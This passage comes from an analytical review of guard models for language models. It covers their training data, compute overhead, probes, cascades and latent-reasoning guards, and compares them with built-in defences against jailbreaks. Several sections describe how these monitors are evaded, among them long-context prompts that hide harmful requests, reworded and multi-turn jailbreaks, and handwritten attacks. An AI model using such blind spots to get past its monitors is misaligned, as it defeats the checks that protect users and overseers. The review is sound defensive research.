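Comparing two models can't separate these causes, because the models differ in all of these ways at once. Alibaba also trained YuFeng-XGuard to explain its verdicts, which might help it judge reasoning regardless of the size of its training set. The benchmark's unsafe prompts come from S-Eval, and several people who worked on S-Eval also worked on YuFeng-XGuard, so the guard's training data may have been unusually similar to the test.

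At 0.6 billion parameters, YuFeng-XGuard gained 2.8 points on prompts and almost nothing on final answers, roughly the reverse of the pattern in the larger pair. This is another reason to doubt that the amount of data is the main cause, because if it were, I would expect both sizes to improve in the same places. A proper test would train Qwen3-8B several times on nested subsets of one dataset and change nothing else.

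Some evidence also suggests that a smaller training set can work as well as a larger one. Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on Aegis 2.0, which has about 32,000 examples outside its test set. The resulting model matched WildGuard's average F1 across three public tests, with well under half as much data. It also beat Llama Guard 3, which Meta built on the same base model. Ghosh and colleagues were testing their own model, but one of the three tests was WildGuard's, so the choice of tests doesn't obviously favour Aegis.

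Large training sets do not guarantee good results on unfamiliar material. The larger PolyGuard's F1 fell to 4.6% on one kind of disguised prompt in *TRACE*, despite its 1.91 million training examples. Mo and colleagues found a similar weakness when they fine-tuned several guards on about 20,600 examples and tested them on two held-back sources. Qwen3Guard-8B's F1 for unsafe conversations was 91.3% on familiar sources and 36.9% on the new ones, while Llama Guard 3's fell from 90.5% to 66.1%. F1 also drops when unsafe examples are rarer, which may account for part of the decline. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell much less, from 89.0% to 81.5%. Still, a developer who can afford another 20,000 examples would probably do better to collect them from new sources than from the old ones.

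In January 2026, Anthropic described a linear probe that it had trained on about a quarter of its dataset. The company found that training on more of the data did not improve the probe. On recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5.

This fits with how little a probe has to learn. Anthropic describes a probe that reads 4,096 numbers from each of a model's 46 layers. It needs one weight for each number, or about 188,000 in all, whereas a fine-tuned guard may have billions of adjustable parameters. The numbers the probe reads from the protected model already represent most of what the text means. The training method still mattered, since the probe did worse when Anthropic stopped smoothing its scores over neighbouring tokens and giving extra weight to the most suspicious ones. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than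 the fine-tuned classifiers did.

The benefit of more data depends on the detector. Anthropic's fine-tuned classifiers kept improving as the dataset grew, while its probe stopped improving at a quarter of the dataset. GradSafe is a more extreme case because it uses only four reference prompts, presumably far fewer than the probe needed.

### Ways to need less data

The simplest way to reduce the data needed is to start from an existing guard model. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned both Llama Guard and plain Llama 2 on ToxicChat, a dataset whose labelling rules differ from those used in Llama Guard's original training. Llama Guard needed only 20% of the training examples to do about as well as Llama 2 did with all of them. It had evidently learned something general about unsafe text from its earlier training.

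Anthropic's result seems to conflict with this. Its classifiers worked best when built from a base model with no safety training, apparently because a model that already classifies all talk of explosives as harmful is harder to train on a rule that covers only chemical weapons. But Anthropic had plenty of data to teach the new rule. A developer with 1,000 examples will probably gain more than it loses by starting from an existing guard.

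A developer can also put examples in the prompt instead of training on them. Inan and colleagues gave Llama Guard OpenAI's moderation categories, with descriptions and two to four examples of each. Its AUPRC on OpenAI's test set rose from 0.837 to 0.872, slightly above the 0.856 of OpenAI's moderation service. The examples included harmless texts that looked unsafe, so somebody still had to choose them carefully. Each added example also lengthens the prompt that the guard has to process every time.

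gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads a policy at run time, needs no labelled examples of a new harm at all. In *TRACE*, its 20-billion-parameter version scored 87.0% on prompts and 81.4% on final answers, within about two points of Qwen3Guard-8B. It was also the best of the six models tested at naming the category of harm, although it managed only 62%. Help Net Security reports OpenAI's own caveat that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better on complex risks. The developer also needs some labelled cases to find out whether the model is applying the policy as intended. And the data hasn't disappeared, because OpenAI had already trained the model on policy-labelling tasks.

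#### Generating and distilling

Generating examples from a constitution, as Anthropic does, removes most of the labelling but requires a capable model that will write harmful text. Smaller developers can use open models. Ghosh and colleagues used an early Mistral model that complied with many harmful requests, and *TRACE* used versions of Qwen and Gemma with their refusals removed. These models are good enough for threats and scams, but a small model's instructions for making a nerve agent may well be wrong, and a guard trained on them would learn to recognise incorrect chemistry.

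Distillation trains a small model to reproduce the scores of a large one. A human label is either 1 (harmful) or 0 (not harmful), but a large guard might score a clearly harmful text 0.95 and a borderline one 0.6, and the small model can learn from that difference. When Anthropic trained its probe on scores from a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4 instead of the labels from its synthetic data, the probe performed about the same.

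That isn't very encouraging, but Anthropic's labels already cost almost nothing. Distillation should be more useful to a developer who has many unlabelled conversations and access to a good large guard. It still needs the conversations, and the small guard will tend to copy the large one's mistakes.

#### Learning from a few examples of a new attack

Anthropic suggests "jailbreak rapid response" as a complement to its classifiers, citing *Rapid Response* (2024), a paper on mitigating jailbreaks with a few examples. This is plausible because a new jailbreak usually puts a familiar kind of harmful request in a new form. A guard that already detects the harm only has to learn the form, and a language model can turn a handful of examples into many variations. The developer also needs harmless text in the same form, or the guard may learn to block the form itself, as one Llama model seems to have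 done after adversarial training. Someone also has to monitor what users do to notice new attacks.

Updating a guard can also undo some of its earlier training. When Mo and colleagues fine-tuned single guards on one type of threat after another, the guards became worse at identifying categories of harm overall. They instead propose a set of small specialist guards and a router, a model that selects which specialists examine each conversation. To cover a new type of threat, they train one new specialist, leave the others unchanged, and retrain the router on 20% of the data from all the types. This preserved performance better, but it still requires more than a few examples, because the developer has to keep a good sample of the old data and collect enough new data to train a specialist.

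The biggest success was in detecting AI agents that break their rules, where a specialist guard with 0.6 billion parameters reached an F1 of 94.4%, against 80.6% for a general guard of the same size. This may make the method look better than it is, since three of the nine source datasets deal specifically with agents, and records of an agent's actions look quite unlike ordinary conversation.

#### Harmless traffic for the threshold

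Whichever method developers use, they need harmless conversations to set the threshold, and confirming a low false refusal rate takes many of them. If the true rate is p, the chance that a guard blocks none of n independent harmless conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n. So to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer has to test the guard on about 3,000 harmless conversations and find that it blocks none.

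A small company's own traffic is a better guide for setting a guard's threshold than WildChat, the public dataset Anthropic uses. People who talk to a pharmacy's chatbot ask about overdoses more often than WildChat's users do, and GradSafe's threshold failed badly when it was moved from invented conversations to real ones. The company doesn't have to label all of its traffic. If the guard runs on 10,000 past conversations and flags 50, a person need read only those 50 to estimate how often it would block a harmless conversation. Finding out what the guard misses takes a separate set of known attacks.

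### Who still has a data problem

The need for data is now a much weaker objection to guard models for a small developer with ordinary needs. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard are free to download, Aegis 2.0 offers training data for commercial use, and gpt-oss-safeguard accepts a written policy. The developer still has to test the guard, which might take someone a few days. The objection is stronger for a small developer that wants to build a competitive guard from scratch, but few have any reason to do so.

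A large developer can generate and label text cheaply, but realistic attacks are harder to obtain. Anthropic paid $95,000 in its first large red-teaming programme, or about $20 for each of the estimated 4,720 hours participants spent. It has since trained classifiers on some red-teamers' attempts and kept other people's for testing. Developers must keep collecting attacks because old ones are a poor guide to next year's, but these are small sums for a company with billions in revenue.

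The objection is strongest where examples are scarce for everyone. Llama Guard's dataset had only 89 prompts about suicide and self-harm. The split leaves about 22 of them for testing, too few to measure performance precisely. Mo and colleagues drew on nine datasets and still found only 70 examples that were purely about child abuse and 132 about mental health crises. Paying for more labels doesn't help when there are too few texts to label, and for some of these subjects it would be illegal or unethical to generate them freely.

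A similar problem arises with languages. All of Llama Guard's fine-tuning data was in English, and Inan and colleagues do not guarantee that it works in other languages. In *TRACE*, 17 of the 18 guards, including the original Llama Guard, scored higher on Chinese prompts than on English ones. The Chinese prompts were probably easier, since it seems unlikely that a guard trained in English understands Chinese better. PolyGuard's data averages about 112,000 examples for each of its 17 languages, but thousands of other languages have no comparable data.

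Translation can supply some of the missing data in a language that a model handles well, but it cannot supply local slang, local names for drugs or the way people in a particular place would ask for a weapon. A developer also has to find harmless conversations in that language before setting a threshold, and there may be no public collection to use.

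## How much compute a guard model adds

Training a guard takes little compute by the standards of language models. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 24, 60 and 120 GPU-hours for guards with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. A GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour, and the largest guard used four chips for 30 hours. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, training it would cost $360.

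The true total was higher, because Liu and colleagues trained each model size three times with different random seeds, which comes to 612 GPU-hours, and their figures leave out the work of choosing settings. They also started from versions of GuardReasoner, which its developers had already trained as a guard. But a small company could afford even several times this amount of compute.

Inan and colleagues don't report how long Llama Guard took to train, but their settings allow an estimate. They trained for 500 steps on eight Nvidia A100 chips, with a batch size of 2 and a sequence length of 4,096 tokens. The batch size was presumably per chip, which gives 8,000 examples and at most 32.8 million tokens. They describe the run as about one pass through their roughly 10,500 examples, and a total batch of 2 would have covered only 1,000. By the 6 × N × D rule, training took about 6 × 7 billion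 × 32.8 million, or 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. An A100 can do 312 trillion FLOPs per second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so the run would need about three GPU-hours, or 23 minutes on the eight chips.

When Xie and colleagues called the training of such guards resource-intensive, they had a better case on the data than on the compute.

### When a guard pays back its training

GradSafe, their gradient detector, avoids the training but makes every check more expensive. A guard with N parameters judges a text in one forward pass, at 2N FLOPs per token. A gradient detector of the same size also needs a backward pass, which brings its cost to about 6N. If D is the number of tokens in the guard's training and T the number it has screened since, the two have used the same compute when

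6ND + 2NT = 6NT

N cancels out, leaving T = 1.5D. With Llama Guard's 32.8 million training tokens, T is about 49 million, or 98,000 prompts of 500 tokens each. A service that receives 10,000 prompts a day would reach that total in ten days, while one that receives 100 a day would take nearly three years.

The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Tokens screened before the guard is cheaper | Prompts of 500 tokens |
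|---|---|---|
| None | 49 million | 98,000 |
| The detector shares the protected model's forward pass | 98 million | 197,000 |
| The guard's developer needs ten training runs | 492 million | 983,000 |
| The detector runs on a protected model with 70 billion parameters | 3.4 million | 6,800 |
| The operator downloads a finished guard | 0 | 0 |

The second row applies if the detector can reuse the protected model's own forward pass, so only the backward pass, at 4N, is extra. The fourth row is probably closer to the choice a large service would face. GradSafe gets its signal from a chatbot's refusal training, so an operator would normally run it on the protected model, however large that is, while a guard model can stay small.

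The calculation also assumes that both methods process the same number of tokens, but Llama Guard has to process its list of harm categories as well as the prompt. If the list takes 400 tokens and the prompt 100, the guard uses 500 × 2N = 1,000N FLOPs and the gradient detector uses 100 × 6N = 600N, so the guard uses more compute in total however many prompts it checks. The operator can reduce the guard's compute by storing the intermediate results for the list and reusing them, because the list comes before the conversation and stays the same.

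The same rule gives the gradient detector's inference overhead. The protected model uses 2N per token on both the prompt and the reply, while the detector uses 6N per token on the prompt only. The detector therefore adds 150% when the prompt and reply are equally long, and 30% when the prompt has 100 tokens and the reply has 900. A detector that saves three GPU-hours of training can thus need a lot of extra compute to run. This argument applies only to gradient methods. A detector like that of Chen and colleagues uses a probability the protected model has already computed, so a guard never makes up for its training compute by using less at inference.

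### The 23.7% overhead and how it fell

Anthropic estimated the overhead of the 2025 Constitutional Classifiers at 23.7%. It took a random sample of Claude.ai conversations, applied its estimated costs per input and output token, and assumed an efficient implementation that stores and reuses intermediate results. The figure covers the two Claude 3.5 Haiku classifiers, which guarded the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Together, the classifiers processed each token about once, so the overhead should be close to the ratio of Haiku's running cost to Sonnet's.

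A guard as large as the protected model would roughly double the compute, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Anthropic's first prototype used Sonnet to guard Sonnet, and the company switched to the smaller Haiku partly to reduce the overhead. The switch sacrificed some robustness, since larger classifiers were consistently more robust when Anthropic trained five sizes on the same amount of data.

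The exchange classifier of January 2026 made the problem worse by adding 50% to the guard's compute, and Anthropic responded with a cascade. A small classifier checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a second classifier, which costs three times as much to run. If running the second classifier on everything costs 1, the cascade costs

1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43

The first stage accounts for 0.33 of this, or 77%, which is also the share that Anthropic reports.

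A cascade works because its two stages can use different thresholds. The operator can set the first threshold low, since a false alarm there leads only to another check. A missed attack matters more because the second stage never examines it. If the first stage sends 98% of attacks to the second, and the second blocks 95% of those, the system blocks about 93%. Even a perfect second stage could not raise that above 98%. Anthropic set the first threshold so that the small classifier flagged the vast majority of attacks recorded in the company's internal red-teaming.

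By this arithmetic, the cascade should use 2.3 times less compute than its second stage alone. Anthropic reports a 5.4-fold reduction, but measured it against the exchange classifier, which used an older model. Replacing that classifier with the updated one, in a better-optimised system, reduced compute by a factor of three before any cascade was added, which leaves a factor of only 1.8 for the cascade itself. The gap between 1.8 and 2.3 may be due to rounding, since Anthropic gives several of these numbers approximately.

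The first stage of this cascade uses a third as much compute as the second and runs on all traffic, so no choice of threshold could have reduced the total below a third of the compute needed to run the second stage alone. Replacing the small classifier with a linear probe removes that limit. The probe uses almost no compute and passed on about 5.5% of traffic in Anthropic's month-long trial, so the system uses about 0.055 times the compute of the second stage alone, compared with 0.43 for the original cascade, a roughly eightfold reduction.

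| System | Compute, with the earlier pair of classifiers at 100 | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | – |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 1.5 times as much |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5.4 times less |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 7.9 times less |

Anthropic advertises a compute saving of about 40 times (150 ÷ 3.5), measured against the exchange classifier, which used more compute than the earlier pair it replaced. Measured against that pair, the saving is about 29 times (100 ÷ 3.5). This is still a large improvement, and Anthropic had no need to use the most compute-intensive design as the baseline.

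Anthropic estimates the new overhead at roughly 1% of the protected model's compute "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". This roughly fits the earlier figure, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%, although the protected models differ. The share would be larger for a model that uses less compute. If a model used a fifth as much compute as Opus 4.0, the same guard on the same traffic would add about 5%.

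The overhead also depends on what people ask. Anthropic's 5.5% comes from general traffic, and a service for chemistry students would presumably send far more to the second stage. If it sent 40%, the guard would use about seven times as much compute. The problem could be worse for the design that Anthropic attributes to OpenAI, in which a fast first classifier checks only whether a conversation is about a sensitive topic such as biology. At a biology company, that classifier would send nearly every conversation to the next stage.

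### How a linear probe works

For each token, Anthropic's probe joins the activations from all the protected model's layers into one long list, ψ, multiplies each number in it by a learned weight and adds up the results with a constant b. The sigmoid function turns the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(W · ψ + b)

W is the list of weights.

A probe that judged every token separately would be jumpy. Anthropic therefore averages the sums (the logits) over the latest 16 tokens during training:

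z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) ÷ 16

Suppose one token has a logit of 6 and the 15 before it each have a logit of −2. That token alone would score 0.998 and stop the answer, but the average logit across all 16 is −1.5, which gives a score of 0.18. In use, Anthropic replaces this average with a running one. Each new value is a weighted average, with fixed weights, of the latest logit and the previous value, so the software stores one number between tokens instead of the last 16 logits.

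The training loss deals with a second difficulty. Each exchange has a single label, so, as with the output classifier of 2025, an ordinary loss would raise the score of a harmless opening merely because some exchanges that begin that way turn harmful. Anthropic's loss for the probe instead gives each position a weight that depends on how suspicious the probe already finds it:

loss = Σ wₜ × BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(z̄ ÷ τ)

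The temperature τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores, and Anthropic set it to 1. Here is an invented exchange with three positions:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Weighted loss | Loss with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed logit | −3 | −2 | 2 | – | – |
| Weight | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.976 | – | – |
| Penalty if the exchange is harmful | 3.05 | 2.13 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 1.77 |
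| Penalty if it is harmless | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.13 | 2.08 | 0.77 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe scored it correctly, with low scores for the innocent opening and a high score for the end. Equal weights would penalize the low scores on the opening, while Anthropic's weights hardly do. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the end is a false alarm that would have cut off the answer, and Anthropic's weighted loss is nearly three times the equally weighted loss.

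A probe that reads d numbers from each of L layers does one multiplication and one addition per number, or 2 × L × d FLOPs per token. Anthropic illustrates this with Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, using 46 layers of width 4,096, and gets about 377,000. But the model actually has 62 layers of width 5,376, according to the architecture Google publishes in Ji (2025), *Gemma explained*, which gives about 667,000. With either figure, a probe needs far less compute than a separate guard model. Even a small guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion FLOPs per token, 12,000 times the corrected figure.

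The last and largest reduction in guard compute therefore came from the critics' idea of using signals inside the protected model. GradSafe uses gradients, which require a backward pass, while a probe uses activations that the forward pass already produces. Anthropic's system still has a fine-tuned guard as a second stage after the probe. For exchanges that reach this stage, the final logit is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the guard's.

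Combining a probe with a separate classifier improves accuracy as well as saving compute. Anthropic compared how its detectors ranked recorded jailbreak attempts and found that the probe agreed less with a separate classifier than two separate classifiers did with each other. Pairing the probe with one small classifier also worked better than pairing two classifiers, even though the two classifiers used more compute.

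### What a cheap probe can miss

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and compared them with Gemini models prompted to do the same job. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The probe they selected had a higher error than a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.64% against 2.04%), but a lower error than the smaller Flash Lite (3.71%). This error is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

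The cascade has two thresholds on the probe's score. The system allows prompts that score below the lower threshold, blocks those above the upper one, and sends the rest to the larger model, Flash. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. A different setting still beat Flash alone with about a fiftieth of the compute, which implies that Flash checked only around 2% of prompts. The error bars are wide, so the evidence that the cascade makes fewer errors than Flash is weaker than the evidence that it uses far less compute. Google now uses such probes in the public versions of Gemini.

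The basic linear probe in this study does badly on very long prompts because it averages its score over the whole prompt, so a few suspicious tokens barely change the result. When Kramár and colleagues hid short harmful requests in prompts of up to about a million tokens, the probe missed 99% of them. Training on long prompts could help, but their activations don't fit in the chips' memory, and moving them in and out made training 22 times as expensive.

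The researchers instead changed how the probe combines its scores. The design they chose averages scores over windows of ten tokens, giving more weight to the tokens that look most relevant, and keeps the highest average. It missed only 3% of the long attacks, although they had trained it only on short prompts. The better design therefore gave most of the benefit of using 22 times the compute. Probes are also small enough to train many times. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the best one. Doing the same for a guard with 8 billion parameters would take 12,000 GPU-hours at Liu and colleagues' rate.

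Ball and Gluch (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under cryptographic assumptions, some language models have no efficient prompt filter that can distinguish every harmful prompt from a harmless one. A filter that uses much less compute than the model it protects therefore probably can't be relied on to catch every harmful prompt.

### Guards that reason before they answer

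FLOPs are a poor measure of running time for guards that write out their reasoning. GuardReasoner writes about 269 tokens of reasoning before its verdict, which adds only about 27% to the guard's arithmetic for a 1,000-token conversation. But in tests by Liu and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter version took 27 times as long as Llama Guard 3. Writing a token takes longer than reading one because the chip has to fetch all the guard's parameters from memory for each token it writes, whereas it can use a single fetch to read many tokens at once.

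Several groups have tried to keep the benefit of reasoning without the writing. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, describe CoLaGuard, which reasons in its activations. Normally a language model turns its last layer's activations into a word and then takes that word as its next input. CoLaGuard skips the word for six steps and feeds the activations straight back in. Models learn to take in words, however, so raw activations are an unfamiliar kind of input. Sai and colleagues therefore mix them with an average of the embeddings of the likeliest next words:

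input = 0.6 × activations + 0.4 × average embedding

The guard is first trained to write out its reasoning in full. Each later round of training replaces one written step with a silent one, until no written reasoning is left. The silent steps seem to help, since the same trained guard had an F1 of 80.9% with none of them and 83.8% with all six.

At 8 billion parameters, CoLaGuard took 342 milliseconds per query, while GuardReasoner took 4,408, or 12.9 times as long. CoLaGuard generated 12.9 tokens compared with GuardReasoner's 289, and their F1 scores were nearly identical. Llama Guard 3 took 111 milliseconds, but its F1 score was about eight points lower.

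Liu and colleagues let their guard, RealGuard, decide when to stop. After each silent step it computes the probability that its reasoning is finished, and gives its verdict once this passes 0.7 or it has taken six steps. The largest version averaged 1.6 steps. A separate small model can write an explanation afterwards if a human reviewer wants one, which takes another 245 milliseconds. Their measurements put several guards on the same footing:

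| Guard | Milliseconds per input | Reasoning | F1 on prompts | F1 on replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 29 | None | 68.8 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 64 | None | 83.7 | 79.1 |
| CoLaGuard, 8B | 59 | 6 silent steps | 79.4 | 81.7 |
| RealGuard, 8B | 57 | 1.6 silent steps | 82.8 | 81.6 |
| GuardReasoner, 8B | 792 | 269 written tokens | 81.0 | 81.0 |

The figures for Qwen3Guard count its "controversial" label as safe. Qwen3Guard does no reasoning, yet it scored highest on prompts and took about as long as the two silent reasoners. Reasoning looks much more valuable when the only comparison is with Llama Guard 3. Qwen3Guard had over nine times as many training examples as RealGuard, so a developer may be able to use more data to make up for a lack of reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained a guard from the same starting point to give verdicts directly, its average F1 was two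 points below RealGuard's and it was no faster. Silent reasoning therefore seems to improve accuracy modestly with little or no added delay, but it requires longer training.

CoLaGuard and RealGuard take their silent steps one after another. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents LR-Guard, which processes all its steps in one pass. It adds 32 learned tokens to the end of the prompt. Eight represent the case that the prompt is safe, eight the case that it is unsafe, and sixteen the comparison between them. Training pushes the activations at these positions towards those of ARBITER, a slower guard that writes out the same three stages in full.

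| | ARBITER, milliseconds per input | LR-Guard, milliseconds per input | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input at a time, full output | 9,821 | 505 | 19.4 times |
| One input at a time, verdict only | 9,360 | 70 | 133 times |
| 50 inputs together, full output | 664 | 61 | 10.9 times |
| 50 inputs together, verdict only | 558 | 25 | 22.6 times |

The full output includes the words that made a prompt unsafe, and writing it takes most of LR-Guard's 505 milliseconds. An operator who needs only a verdict can skip the full output. Processing 50 inputs together uses the chip far more efficiently, because they share each fetch of the parameters. But the times in those rows are averages over the batch, so 50 inputs at 61 milliseconds each take about three seconds, and a user may have to wait for the whole batch to finish.

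Differences of this kind make speeds from separate papers hard to compare. GuardReasoner took 4,408 milliseconds in one test above and 792 in another, probably because Liu and colleagues processed eight inputs at a time. Islam and colleagues warn against comparing absolute times across studies and prefer to measure each guard's speed-up over its own teacher. However, a slow teacher makes that speed-up larger, and ARBITER takes more than nine seconds to generate arguments for both sides of every prompt. An operator choosing a guard would learn more by timing the candidates on its own hardware, including an ordinary classifier.

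## Whether guards or built-in defences stop more jailbreaks

A fair comparison uses the same attacks on the same model and changes only the defence. Anthropic did this in 2025 with a random tenth of the prompts from its first red-teaming programme, and ran a similar test with machine-generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons. The table gives the share of prompts that led to a harmful answer.

| Defences on the Claude model | Red-teamers' prompts | Machine-generated prompts |
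|---|---|---|
| None | about 16% | close to 100% |
| Safety training | about 14% | 86% |
| Safety training and an input guard | 2% | – |
| Safety training, input guard and output guard | 0.5% | 4.4% |

The success rates without defences differ so much between the two columns because of how Anthropic chose the prompts. Red-teamers had often reworded the forbidden questions to evade the guards, and Anthropic thinks this is why even a model with no safety training seldom gave a harmful answer. For the machine-generated set, Anthropic removed every prompt that failed against such a model, so the success rate without defences had to be close to 100%. The machine-generated test also had a lower threshold for success. An answer counted if it covered a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted model's answer, including at least two harmful ones, whereas the red-teamers' prompts had to obtain half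 the detail. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) makes the general point that a defence's measured effectiveness depends on how researchers define and detect success.

The proportions were similar in both tests. Safety training stopped about an eighth of the red-teamers' prompts that worked without it, and about a seventh of the machine-generated ones. The two guards then stopped roughly 95% of the remaining prompts in each test.

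Both tests probably understate how much safety training helps. People trying to break a Claude model don't spend much time on plain requests that it will refuse, and Anthropic built the machine-generated set partly from published techniques for getting past trained refusals. The guards also had an advantage in the red-teamers' test, because Anthropic had set them so strictly that they blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic. Later guards that blocked far less ordinary traffic did even better on the same prompts, but the red-teamers had not written those prompts to attack the later guards.

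Anthropic also compared its own guards with the ordinary safety training of 2024, not with the strongest built-in defences. GPT-6 Astra's refusal rate of over 90% comes from another company and a different set of attacks, so it can't go in the table, but it suggests that 14% understates what training can achieve now.

A guard may also mostly catch attempts that would have failed anyway, as GradSafe did in the *SoK* benchmark. *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a study of guards that work on encrypted text, reports that Llama Guard flagged about 61% of the prompts in six families of attack and lowered the attack success rate from 11.0% to 7.1%. The rate would have fallen to 4.3% if Llama Guard had caught successful and unsuccessful attempts equally often. GradSafe flagged 38% of the prompts and lowered the rate only to 10.8%.

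### Retrained models and guards in long conversations

Built-in defences did better than guards in the most direct comparison of the two. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared five guards, including WildGuard and GuardReasoner, with three methods that retrain the protected model, including circuit breakers. The tests used three collections of multi-turn jailbreaks, plus harmless conversations that GPT-4o wrote on the same topics so that a detector could not succeed by recognising the topic.

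| Collection | F1, five guards | F1, three built-in defences |
|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | 0.60–0.71 | 0.83–0.88 |
| SafeDialBench | 0.63–0.73 | 0.82–0.85 |
| SafeMTData | 0.53–0.69 | 0.81–0.83 |

The weakest built-in defence beat the strongest guard on every collection, and the built-in defences also raised fewer false alarms. The gap was large, but the comparison was not quite even. A retrained model does not produce a score for how suspicious a conversation looks, so Yan and colleagues gave it the conversation up to each turn and counted a refusal as a detection. The guards judged each turn separately. Any defence, whether a guard or built in, has a clear advantage against gradual attacks if it can see the earlier turns. Anthropic's exchange classifier, which reads the whole conversation, was not among the guards tested.

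Yan and colleagues also measured how early each defence reacted. On average, the guards flagged the attack up to 0.9 turns after the model's first harmful answer, while the built-in defences refused 0.2 to 0.6 turns before it. This delay is a weakness in a guard that judges finished turns, but a guard that checks each answer before the user sees it can react in the same turn and still be in time.

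The conversations were recordings, so no attacker changed tactics when a retrained model refused. Yan and colleagues were promoting a third approach, a small detector that tracks how the protected model's hidden states change from turn to turn. The detector had the highest F1 score in all three collections. The researchers had no obvious reason to favour the built-in defences over the guards, but they had some reason to choose a test in which looking at one turn at a time works badly.

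### One forbidden subject

An older study, *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), tested whether either kind of defence could manage a much easier job, which was only to stop models from helping a user make a bomb. An answer counted as a failure only if it gave enough detail to build a lethal device and went beyond what Wikipedia offers. People judged the answers, because an automatic judge could itself be used as a guard and would then be perfect by its own standard.

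In one study, researchers tested seven OpenAI and Anthropic models with ordinary safety training, three versions of GPT-3.5 that they had trained further on 3,725 attacks, five existing classifiers and a classifier of their own. On 321 jailbreaks published by other researchers, only the two GPT-3.5 models without the extra training gave harmful answers, to 4% and 7% of the prompts. All five existing classifiers caught every successful jailbreak without blocking any ordinary requests.

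Newer attacks were harder to stop, and every defence failed at least once. The three adversarially trained models resisted an automated search that produced prompts similar to their training data, but a simple handwritten request got harmful answers from all three. It worked in one out of ten attempts on one model, five on another and six on the third. GPT-4o, prompted to act as a classifier, did very well against three kinds of attack but failed completely against a fourth.

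These results can't show which kind of defence was better, because Wang and colleagues scored the two differently. They scored a model by its attack success rate and counted any rate above zero as a failure. They scored a classifier by the share of ordinary requests it would block at the threshold needed to catch every successful jailbreak, and counted any share above 5% as a failure. Suppose three successful jailbreaks receive scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. Catching all three requires a threshold of 0.2, and if 12% of ordinary requests score at least that high, the classifier's result is 12%, which is a failure.

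This is a harsh measure, because one jailbreak with a very low score decides the result. The researchers' own classifier missed only one of 321 prompts (0.3%), but it had no adjustable threshold, so its official result was 100%. It otherwise did best of the classifiers, and in an online challenge people found six successful attacks in more than 3,000 attempts. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic and later helped develop Constitutional Classifiers. They plainly had hopes for guards, so their report that their own guard failed is more believable.

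### Guards alone and in combination

The broadest recent comparison is *CASCADE*, in which Luo and Han of the National University of Singapore examined 19 attacks and 15 defences without proposing a defence of their own. Some earlier studies had given an attack one try at each harmful request and others had given it many, so their success rates were not comparable. Luo and Han gave competing attacks the same number of tries, between 5 and 80 depending on the type of attack, and counted a request as jailbroken if any try succeeded.

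They ran five effective attacks against Vicuna and GPT-3.5, two old models that are easy to jailbreak, so that differences between the defences would show. The table gives the average relative reduction in attack success.

| Where the defence acts | Defence | Guard parameters | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the prompt | PromptGuard | 86 million | 54.0% |
| On the prompt | WildGuard | 7 billion | 79.9% |
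| On the prompt | PromptGuard and WildGuard | 7.1 billion | 86.7% |
| On the prompt | Four guards | 34 billion | 95.4% |
| Inside the prompt | Self-Reminder with examples of refusals | None | 30.5% |
| On the answer | YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | 15.8% |
| On the answer | Llama Guard | 8 billion | 67.0% |
| On the answer | GuardReasoner | 8 billion | 67.2% |
| On the answer | WildGuard | 7 billion | 70.8% |
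| On the answer | Llama Guard and WildGuard | 15 billion | 83.7% |
| On the answer | Four guards | 31 billion | 87.6% |
| On both | Two guards on each | 35 billion | 94.6% |

Protective instructions, the only built-in defence in the comparison, did much worse than nearly all the guards. PromptGuard, a very small classifier from Meta, by itself stopped more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. YuFeng-XGuard did surprisingly badly here despite scoring highest on final answers in *TRACE*, which suggests that one benchmark is not enough for choosing a guard.

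Adding guards helped, but the guards missed many of the same attacks. Llama Guard let through 33.0% of the successful attacks and WildGuard 29.2%. If their mistakes were unrelated, the two together should let through about 9.6%, but they let through 16.3%. (This is only a rough check, because the figures are averages over attacks with different numbers of tries.) All four answer guards together let through only four percentage points less than that pair.

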